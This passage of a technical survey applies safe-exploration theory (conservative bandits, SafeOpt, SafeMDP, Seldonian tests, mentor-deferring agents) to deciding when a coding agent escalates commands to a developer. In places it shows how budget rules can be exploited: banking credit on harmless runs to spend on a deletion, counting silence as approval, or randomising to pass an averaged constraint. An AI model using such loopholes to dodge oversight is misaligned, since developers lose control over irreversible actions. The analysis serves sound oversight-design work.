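With μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 as before, nine escalations earn the coding agent 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The constraint requires 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 after ten rounds, so it holds even if the tenth action earns nothing. The agent may therefore run a command it knows nothing about in the tenth round. It could not have done so one round earlier, because eight escalations earn 7.2 and nine rounds require 7.29.

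In general, the agent can take one such gamble after (1 − α)/α questions, which is 99 if α is 0.01. Because μ₀ cancels out, raising the stakes doesn't make the agent wait longer unless the designer also lowers α.

After the gamble, the agent's remaining budget depends on how it counts rewards. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, count the rewards the agent has actually received and assume that the next action will earn 0. The constraint then holds with certainty for the rewards received, with no failure probability δ. If the tenth command succeeds, it earns 1 and leaves the budget 0.19 larger than before, so the agent can immediately run another command, and it never has to ask again as long as its commands succeed. A failure reduces the budget by 0.81, slightly more than four successes add. An agent that is right a little more than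 81% of the time could therefore keep going with few questions, even though, given these rewards, it should ask about any command with less than a 90% chance of approval.

Conservative UCB's lower bound rises much more slowly after a success. Its confidence interval allows for noisier rewards than yes-or-no answers, which need only half the width. With one untested class and δ = 0.05, even the narrower interval has a lower end of zero until the class has succeeded four times in a row, and the agent must ask nine questions for each of those four runs. If every run succeeds, the agent asks a total of 115 questions before it can keep running the class without asking more.

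In the theory, the agent learns nothing from those 115 questions, because the default is an arm whose reward is already known. As Du and colleagues note, playing it gives no information about which arm is best. But a developer's answer does show whether they would have approved the command. With Robbins' bound from the previous section, 69 straight approvals are enough to raise the lower bound above 0.9, with a guarantee that holds at all times. An agent that learned from the answers would therefore need fewer questions than one that asked only to build up credit, and it could gather evidence without risking unproven actions.

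Bandit theory also assumes that the agent sees the reward of every arm it plays. A coding agent that runs a command without asking may never find out whether the developer would have approved. Under Du and colleagues' accounting, an agent that counts silence as success adds 0.19 to its budget for an unnoticed mistake when it should subtract 0.81. The constraint would then appear to hold while the true total fell below the required minimum.

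The most serious limitation is that the guarantee is cumulative. The tenth command might delete the only copy of a dataset, and the constraint would still hold, because the deletion is a single 0 among ten rewards. The agent could also build up credit on hundreds of harmless test runs and then use it on a deletion. Lowering α doesn't solve this, because ruling out even one gamble in the first 1,000 commands would require an α below 0.001, and then the agent couldn't try any unproven command in that time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes "trivially hard" when α shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It makes more sense to exclude irreversible commands from the budget, as Taneja and Weber do with the severe classes that can never run unattended.

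### Budgets for commands with features

Kazerouni and colleagues extend the budget to actions described by features, using the linear model from the previous section. The default becomes a baseline policy whose reward can vary from round to round. For example, asking could be worth less at night, when the developer won't reply for hours. Their test applies one worst-case set of weights to the agent's total, rather than a separate worst case to each command.

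The number of rounds in which the agent falls back on the baseline has a proven limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. But the limit rises with the square of the number of features, and also as α shrinks. The proof requires the baseline's reward to stay above some fixed positive level.

In practice, these algorithms choose the default action far more often than the constraint requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* by simulating an agent that could check the constraint exactly. That agent had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more. The constraint therefore added little regret, and most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose lower bounds.

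Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. First, for past actions, their agent adds up the rewards it received and subtracts a margin for luck, which doesn't grow with the number of features. It still uses a lower bound for the next action. Second, when the most promising action is too risky, the agent looks for the most promising action that is safe enough, instead of going straight back to the default. For example, if installing a package were still too risky, a coding agent might run a read-only command to inspect it.

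The experiment tested the changes on 70 sets of ten arms with α = 0.05, and the reported results are from the set on which the new method had the smallest advantage. The new accounting alone cut regret by 43%, and the new way of choosing actions alone cut it by 12%. Together they cut it by more than 51%. In a test with real ratings of jokes, regret also fell by more than half.

The same paper relaxes the constraint so that it applies only at checkpoints. Suppose the developer reviews the agent's record after every ten commands. With μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the agent could run the first command without asking, then ask about the next nine to make up for a failure. This order is better for learning because the agent gets its evidence earlier, but it is worse for a developer who expected the agent to earn the right to act without asking first.

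So far we have assumed that the agent knows μ₀, the reward for asking a question, but developers rarely specify how undesirable an interruption is. Wu and colleagues show that Conservative UCB can learn an unknown μ₀ with regret of the same order as when μ₀ is known. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) finds that the obvious test can then reject actions unnecessarily. The test compares the lowest plausible reward of the new action with 1 − α times the highest plausible reward of the baseline. Suppose both are the same action, with a reward somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. At α = 0.1, the test computes 0.5 − (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = −0.31 and rejects the new action, even though it is identical to the baseline. Cheng instead bounds the difference between the two rewards directly, so that uncertainty common to both cancels out.

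In simulations that started with 20 varied past observations, the separate comparison sent the agent back to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Bounding the difference reduced this to 19.4%, and adding re-evaluation of old decisions using new data reduced it to 0.5%. When all 20 observations came from the baseline, they provided little information about the alternatives. Bounding the difference barely helped in this case, and the agent still fell back in 91.8% of rounds. When Cheng added the re-evaluation, this fell to 12.1%. The true rewards were linear in all these simulations. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the constraint to nonlinear models.

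*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, addresses the problem of a default action from which the agent learns nothing. The agent shows a person two options and learns only which one they prefer. If it fell back on showing the baseline option twice, the answer would be random and the agent would learn nothing. It therefore pairs the baseline with whichever promising option it would learn the most from. The constraint counts only the better option of each pair, so including the baseline is enough to keep the pair safe. The equivalent for a coding agent is to ask about the command it wants to run rather than simply stop and wait for instructions.

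In their simulations with linear preferences, the constraint required a score of at least 95% of the baseline's. An unconstrained algorithm fell to 83.9% and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The conservative algorithm never fell below 99.1%, but had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one. Always showing the baseline option had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm. These figures suggest that caution can add only moderate regret if the agent keeps learning while being cautious. They come from tuned settings outside the range that the proofs cover, so the safety is an experimental result.

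### A floor under every command

A cumulative budget lets good rounds offset bad ones. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, give the example of a cost that alternates between slightly above and slightly below its limit. The total excess stays near zero, although the agent breaks the limit in half of the rounds. They instead add up the excess only from rounds above the limit, and design an algorithm to keep that sum small. When the algorithm chose between controllers for a quadrotor and a building in simulation, the sum was six to nine times lower than with methods that allow offsetting. Their guarantee still permits some violations, and the permitted total grows with the number of rounds, but less than proportionally.

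Another compromise is to let old credit expire. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) applies its limit to a moving window of rounds. With a window of ten commands, the coding agent could still ask nine questions and then gamble, but it couldn't build up enough credit for several gambles in a row.

The *stage-wise* version removes the budget entirely. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the expected reward of every single action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in that round. The agent doesn't know the expected reward, so it chooses only actions whose lower bound clears this level. For the coding agent, this means:

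run the command if L ≥ (1 − α)μ₀; otherwise escalate.

Since μ₀ equals τ, this is the rule from the first section with a slightly lower threshold, and the two are identical when α = 0. At α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.81. Asking nine questions no longer allows the agent to try an unknown command, because the command's lower bound is 0 however much credit the agent has.

Without a budget, the agent needs another way to learn about actions it can't yet show to be safe. Moradipari and colleagues have it play a blend of the baseline and a small random action. The random part is small enough that the blend always meets the constraint, but the agent still learns something about every direction in which actions can vary. They prove that the number of rounds that use the blend grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. In a simulation where the baseline earned 0.5 and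 the floor was 0.4, the blended actions earned about 0.475 and the agent stayed above the floor throughout.

Blending works for a quantity that can vary continuously, such as the power sent through a network, but not for a discrete action such as a deletion. The agent doesn't need to blend, because the developer's answers supply the information that the random part was meant to provide. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) suggests a way to get more out of each observation by applying the stage-wise constraint to many tasks at once and assuming that a few common factors explain the rewards in all of them. If a team's developers differed only in a few such respects, answers from one could help the agent predict the others' answers. The algorithm still begins with blended actions, so an agent that asks questions would need a different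 way to start.

The agent could also randomise, for instance by asking with probability 0.9 and running the command otherwise. If the constraint applies to the average over this random choice, a command that the developer would certainly refuse still passes, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. This is the nine-question gamble within a single round. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) considers constraints that must hold in expectation as well as with high probability. To prevent such gambles, a designer has to apply the floor to the command itself rather than to the average.

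Even then, the floor applies to expected reward, not actual outcomes. A command with a 95% chance of approval meets a threshold of 0.81, but the developer would have refused it one time in twenty.

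## Safe reinforcement learning: a proven-safe set of actions

A stage-wise floor determines whether a given command may run, but it doesn't give the agent a way to get more commands above the floor. Safe reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the safe version looks for ways to do this without trying anything harmful. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm closest to the rule from the first section, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a therapist wants to find the best setting without trying painful ones.

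### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt keeps a *safe set* of actions whose lower bounds are above the threshold, and it never acts outside that set. The coding agent would follow these steps.

1. Start from a seed set of commands that the developer has already cleared, such as running the tests.
2. Compute an interval for each command's probability of approval, using the Gaussian process from the second section. Keep only the part of the interval that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that command.
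3. Enlarge the safe set. If approval changes by at most c per unit of distance between commands, then an admitted command with lower bound L also certifies any command at a distance d for which L − c × d ≥ τ.
4. Within the safe set, pick out the commands that could still turn out to be the best, and the "expanders". An expander is a command that would certify at least one new command if its true probability were as high as the upper end of its interval.
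5. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, observe the result, and return to step 2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action SafeOpt takes has an expected value above the threshold. With the same probability, it finds an action almost as good as the best one it could have reached safely.

The expanders matter because trying mediocre actions is often the best way to enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm that always picks the most promising action in the safe set. On simulated functions, the simpler algorithm sometimes did not try mediocre actions at the edge of the set, so it never expanded the set past them and ended with a worse result.

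Sui and colleagues' test of SafeOpt on film ratings comes closest to predicting a person's approval. The data covered 943 people and 1,682 films, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the person rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one person, the algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which that person had given the top rating. SafeOpt's first four recommendations scored above the average, but the fourth from an algorithm without the safety constraint, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. They report that SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations across the test.

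### How far one command's record reaches

Suppose approval changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and the agent has a lower bound of 0.97 for a command that reformats one source file. At τ = 0.9, this command certifies everything within

(0.97 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.14.

If reformatting a second file in the same folder is 0.05 away, its lower bound is 0.945, and the agent can run it without ever having asked about it. If reformatting the whole project is 0.3 away, its lower bound is 0.82, and the agent escalates.

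With Robbins' bound, a command is certified after 69 straight approvals, when the lower bound on its approval rate passes 0.9. Raising that bound to 0.97, so that it can also certify neighbouring commands, takes 284 approvals in a row. The extra 215 questions are worth asking only if the agent would otherwise have to ask about many neighbours.

Even a command that the developer is certain to approve can certify only commands within (1 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.2 of it. The agent therefore always escalates a command that is farther than this from every command in the safe set. The set can still grow in stages. If a command at distance 0.14 later gets a bound of 0.97, the set extends to distance 0.28.

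SafeOpt learns about an action only by taking it, so it can never cross a gap wider than 0.2 to discover that everything beyond is safe too. A coding agent can ask about a command on the far side without running it, and enough approvals there would start a second safe set. The idea of an expander also shows which questions are worth the interruption. An answer about a command with dozens of close neighbours may save dozens of later questions, but an answer about a one-off command saves none.

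Sui and colleagues also allow a version that drops the distance rule and admits an action when its own lower bound clears the threshold, which is the rule from the first section. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used this version in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* to avoid having to tune c. They started with a safe but poor flight controller and improved it on a real drone without a failure.

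In this version, caution about unfamiliar commands depends on the prior. Far from any data, a Gaussian process has the same mean and standard deviation as before any answers were collected. Both papers set the prior mean to zero, which keeps an unfamiliar command's lower bound below τ. A designer might instead set it to the developer's overall approval rate, say 0.95, because that seems more realistic. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the lower bound two standard deviations below the mean would be 0.91, so the agent would run a command unlike anything it had seen.

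### Admitted for good

In SafeOpt, an action that has entered the safe set never leaves it. The algorithm keeps only the overlap of successive intervals, so a lower bound can rise but not fall. Bottero and colleagues get the same effect by adding each new safe set to the previous one. Keeping actions in the set is sound if the true probabilities never change, because when all the intervals are correct, the highest lower bound so far is as valid as the latest one.

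Suppose the developer approves a command 284 times in a row, giving it a bound of 0.97, and then objects to the next 30 runs because the project is about to be released. An exact bound recomputed from all 314 decisions would be about 0.87, and the agent would go back to asking. Under SafeOpt's rule, the bound stays at 0.97. But by then the new interval would no longer overlap the old one, which can't happen if all the intervals are correct. A designer should treat an empty overlap as a sign that one of the assumptions has failed, and have the agent escalate.

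Berkenkamp and colleagues recompute the safe set from the current bounds alone, so an action can drop out. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) goes further and builds time into the kernel, so that its model accounts for changes in the function over time. For a coding agent, keeping actions in the safe set permanently has little benefit, because it only avoids a few questions about commands whose evidence has weakened.

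### A safe way back

SafeOpt treats each choice as separate, but commands change the project that later commands act on. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extend it to sequences in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action moves the agent from one state to another, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if it meets three conditions:

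- its lower bound clears the threshold;
- the agent can get there from a state it has already admitted;
- from there, the agent can return to the admitted states by passing only through safe ones.

The return may take several steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays above the threshold throughout and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy.

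Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data from Mars. Their simulated rover could drive down slopes that were too steep to climb back up, and one corner of the map held a crater with no way out. A version without the return condition soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. A version that checked for a return route but not for slope entered the crater and attempted an unsafe climb. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

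A database migration could trap a coding agent. The developer would approve the migration, but the only way to undo it is to restore last night's backup. That would erase today's customer orders, so the developer would refuse. Every command in the migration therefore clears τ, but the command to restore the backup does not. With the return condition, the agent asks before the migration, while the developer can still choose whether to run it.

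The theory doesn't include an overseer, so a designer who wants the agent to remain under oversight has to represent the agent's ability to ask questions as part of the state. Restarting the network on a remote machine could cut the connection the agent uses to send questions, even if the developer would approve the restart. Each step should therefore leave the agent able both to ask and to undo, because a quick answer from the developer can't bring back a deleted dataset, and even a perfect backup is of little use if the agent can't find out whether to restore it.

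The return condition is so strict that the agent would escalate every email, however sure it was of approval, because nobody can unsend one. The condition also depends on what the designer counts as part of the state. If the state includes only the files under version control, deleting a developer's unsaved notes looks reversible. SafeMDP's proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, which is reasonable for a rover on a grid but false for an install script downloaded from the internet. If the agent takes a snapshot of the machine before running the script, it can reliably restore the machine's files, but it can't take back anything the script sends out.

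### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt's proof needs four things:

- smoothness, in the form of known limits on how sharply approval can change between similar commands;
- a known limit on the noise in the answers, which must average out to zero;
- a safe start, meaning a seed set whose commands really are above the threshold;
- feedback on the constrained quantity after each action.

The noise limit is easy to supply for yes-or-no answers. A safe start is also easy for an agent that can ask about everything until it has evidence. Physical systems can't do this, and newer work such as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still has to assume a safe start.

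The weak point of this method is its smoothness assumption. Suppose the designer's distance measure puts the second section's two examples, deleting a temporary build folder and deleting the whole project, only 0.1 apart. If the developer almost always approves the first and almost never the second, c has to be about 10, and a command with a bound of 0.97 certifies only commands within 0.007 of it. Because the same c applies everywhere, one badly placed pair reduces how far every command can certify others. If the designer overlooks the pair and keeps c at 0.5, a bound of 0.97 on the first deletion certifies the second. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes SafeOpt's approach as the most popular way to identify a safe set, but notes that finding an upper limit for c is not trivial in practice.

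*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses separate functions for the reward and the constraint, which suits an agent whose developer cares about both finished work and permission. The paper assumes that the agent gets a noisy measurement of both in every round. A coding agent that runs a command without asking can see whether the tests pass, but it often doesn't learn whether the overseer approves. Asking the overseer about a small random sample of the commands it is allowed to run without asking would restore some of this feedback.

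The proven intervals are also very wide. If one observation can reveal one unit of information and δ = 0.05, the formula in Sui and colleagues' proof puts each end of the first-round interval about 90 standard deviations from the mean. Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most such algorithms set the width by hand, which weakens their guarantees in practice.

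### Certifying a whole policy

Researchers can avoid the smoothness assumption by testing a complete policy, the rule an agent uses to choose all its actions, before deploying it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) describe such a test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user picks a minimum level of average performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a promising candidate policy, then computes a lower bound on its performance from the other four fifths. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old policy.

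The separate test data are essential because a search through many policies on the same data would probably find one that looked good by luck. Testing just two candidates can double the chance of an error.

Because the recorded runs come from the old policy, the algorithm weights each run's result by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the new policy gives each action in a 20-step run a probability of 0.9, and the old one gave each 0.5, the run's weight is about 127,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, so a safe bound needs a lot of data. On a standard simulated driving problem, the most rigorous bound needed 900 runs to certify an improvement, or 400 with a better search for candidate policies. An approximate bound needed as few as 50. All versions wrongly certified a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this problem,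 under the permitted 5%.

A coding agent whose record consists of answered questions can skip the reweighting when commands don't affect one another. Suppose a designer tests a new trigger on 500 answered questions that weren't used to fit it. The trigger would have run 400 of the commands without asking, and the developer approved 396 of those 400. The exact lower bound on the trigger's approval rate is 0.977. But that rate is an average. The four refused commands might be four of only five deletions, and a safe set with accurate bounds would never have admitted deletions.

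The guarantee also weakens with each update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k updates, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so a team that retrained its approval model every week would have no overall guarantee within five months unless it used a smaller δ for each update.

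Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) generalise the test in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures a kind of behaviour that the user wants to prevent. A positive g means too much of it. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data.

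Users can set several constraints at once, each with its own δ. This partly solves the problem of the four deletions, because a developer could require a minimum approval rate for deletions alone. If that rate were 95%, the test would need 59 deletions without a refusal. The framework does not cover harms that the user never thought to specify.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They use human comparisons to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then fine-tune a language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, and accept it only if an upper bound on its average harm score passes the test on held-out prompts. With δ set to 10%, they observed no failures in 30 trials. At 95% confidence,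 this rules out a failure rate above 9.5%, which is only just enough to support the promised 10%.

The guarantee in that work assumes that users' prompts stay the same after deployment. It also relies on harm scores from the learned model, not from people. A coding agent that certified its escalation trigger with its own approval model would have this second problem, because the test would pass whenever the model was wrong in the agent's favour. The test data therefore has to come from the developer's actual answers.

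## Pessimistic agents that hand over to a mentor

SafeMDP takes only actions it can undo, so it would escalate every email. In another line of theory, an agent can defer to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that then chooses the action. The agent can learn from the mentor to take irreversible actions that it could not safely try on its own.

### The worst case among plausible models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. The agent considers a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what follows from any sequence of actions. It starts with some degree of belief in each and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following.

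1. Rank the world-models by current belief, and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen share β.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of the models kept. The value is expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with earlier rewards counting for more.
3. Follow the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the coding agent is running out of disk space. It can delete an old folder (action A) or leave the folder alone and work more slowly (action B).

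| What the folder contains | Belief | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Results that take an hour to rebuild | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The only copy of a dataset | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.85, the first two models are enough, because the agent's beliefs in them add up to 0.9. The worst case for A is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.5 for B, so the agent picks A and deletes the folder. At β = 0.95, the agent has to include the third model, which lowers the worst case for A to 0, so it picks B. An agent that maximised the average value would pick A, which averages 0.78.

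The third model therefore has either no influence or complete control, depending on whether β is below 0.9. Like the lower bound L, the worst case is a deliberately low estimate, but it estimates the value of acting, and the agent compares it with the alternatives instead of a fixed threshold.

### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent avoids whatever it doesn't understand, so on its own it would never find out whether the folder was safe to delete. Cohen and Hutter therefore have it consider what the mentor might achieve. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares X with its own worst-case value Y, and defers if

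X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is random positive noise, for example a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.

Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would choose A. At β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws the first model, X is 0.9, so the gap is 0.4, and Z is below it with probability 0.2. If it draws the second, the gap is 0.3 and the probability is 0.15. If it draws the third, it doesn't defer. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 16.5%. At β = 0.85, Y is 0.8 and the same calculation gives 3%.

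The rest of the time, the agent at β = 0.95 picks B without deferring. When it does defer, it does so because the mentor might do better, whereas the rule in the first section escalates because the command might be unwelcome. If a full disk made B unavailable, the worst case would be 0 whatever the agent did, and it would always defer. The rule doesn't account for the burden of interrupting the mentor.

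### Three theorems and their price

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

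The third result concerns safety. If an event has never happened, such as the agent overwriting the team's shared copy of the project, then with high probability a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause it unless the mentor does so first. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to compute whether it has happened.

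The proof relies on a doomsday model, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can therefore distinguish it from the truth. If β is high enough to keep the doomsday model in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is 0. The agent then does something else, or defers if every option has a worst-case value of 0. If the mentor overwrites the shared copy and rewards continue, this refutes the doomsday model, and the agent may later overwrite the copy itself.

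The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in the doomsday model for E. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 5% takes a β of 0.99999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while raises w, because observations rule out other models. But an agent this pessimistic treats harmless novelties the same way. The first use of a new compiler is also unprecedented, and the agent may wait for the mentor to try it.

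These results have major limitations. Cohen and Hutter give no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent, since it would have to track beliefs over an enormous set of models and plan against the worst of them. The proofs also assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models. Otherwise, the worst case the agent considers may not be bad enough for the guarantees to hold. True rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent doesn't keep deferring because its worst case is 0. The first two results hold only in the limit, with no indication of how many steps the agent needs.

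The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already deleted the dataset could satisfy it by doing as well as the mentor would without the dataset. Only the precedent theorem protects the dataset.

### A lower bound on what the mentor would do

A simpler agent is much closer to the rule in the first section. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent imitates the mentor instead of maximizing reward. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent defers to the mentor with the remaining probability. If one plausible model gives the mentor a 0.95 probability of running a command and another gives 0.6, the agent runs it with probability 0.6, skips it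 with probability 0.05 and defers with probability 0.35.

A model counts as plausible if the current belief in it is at least α times the combined belief in all models at least as probable. The true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the initial belief in the true model of the mentor. The lowest probability given by any plausible model is therefore a lower confidence bound that holds at all times, with δ = α/w. Robbins' bound in the second section uses the same idea.

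Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Three in every eight steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of those.

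Their proof also puts a finite cap on the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability that the imitator asks a question. In the toy problem, that cap is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start out equally likely. The theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many to expect.

For realistic agents, even the set of plausible models is too hard to compute. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using this imitator to restrain a more capable agent, but leave open how to approximate it tractably. They suggest that an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The ensemble in the second section would not meet this condition, because its members all predicted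 certain approval after ten approvals.

### Learning from similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because of this difficulty. In their setting, a catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and every action has some probability of avoiding one. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T steps unharmed. Small risks compound, so 1,000 commands that are each 99.9% safe have only a 37% chance of all being safe. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by seeing what the mentor does when asked for help.

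Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. They first prove that this is impossible in general, because any agent whose number of questions grows this slowly is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

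To see why, suppose one feature describes every situation and its range has 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. The wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. If situations are spread evenly over the range, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

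The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and follows these steps:

1. Choose a candidate policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
2. Among the unfamiliar situations it has asked about before, find the nearest one in which the mentor took that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and do as the mentor does.
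3. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
4. Occasionally ask at random, and lower the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Both are needed, because a single mistake could be catastrophic without the distance check, and many small mistakes could add up without the weights.

The distance check relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the agent in situation s copies the action the mentor chose in an earlier situation s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's own action in s by at most L × (distance from s to s′). Here L is a fixed constant rather than the lower bound. For example, if the mentor restarted a web server yesterday, the assumption implies that restarting a nearly identical one today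 can't be much more dangerous than whatever the mentor would do today.

SafeOpt makes a similar smoothness assumption, but it requires the smoothness constant in advance and this agent doesn't. The agent only needs a correct measure of distance to past situations, though that is still hard to get for shell commands, since similar text can have very different effects.

### High reward despite irreversible errors

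An agent could avoid catastrophe without ever achieving anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. In its example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). No agent can tell them apart without help or prior knowledge.

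Their regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters Hell therefore keeps accumulating regret, while Cohen and Hutter's long-run comparison would not count this loss. The proof splits the regret into the part due to reaching worse situations than the mentor and the part due to choosing worse actions in them. An agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor keeps both parts small.

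With n features describing each situation, both regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero, though this can be extremely slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one feature and 534,000 with ten. The agent needs a past answer near every situation it might meet, and each added feature multiplies the number of answers required.

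Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that it effectively needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They note that starting from existing demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions to the mentor. A developer's command history might serve as these demonstrations. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for more practical methods, in which an agent has to decide when to yield control to an expert it never interacted with in training.

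Both Plaut papers assume a mentor who always answers and whose policy never changes. The second assumption matters because an agent that has almost stopped asking would be slow to notice a change. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee offers no protection if the mentor is careless. For high-stakes uses, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

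### From taking over to approving

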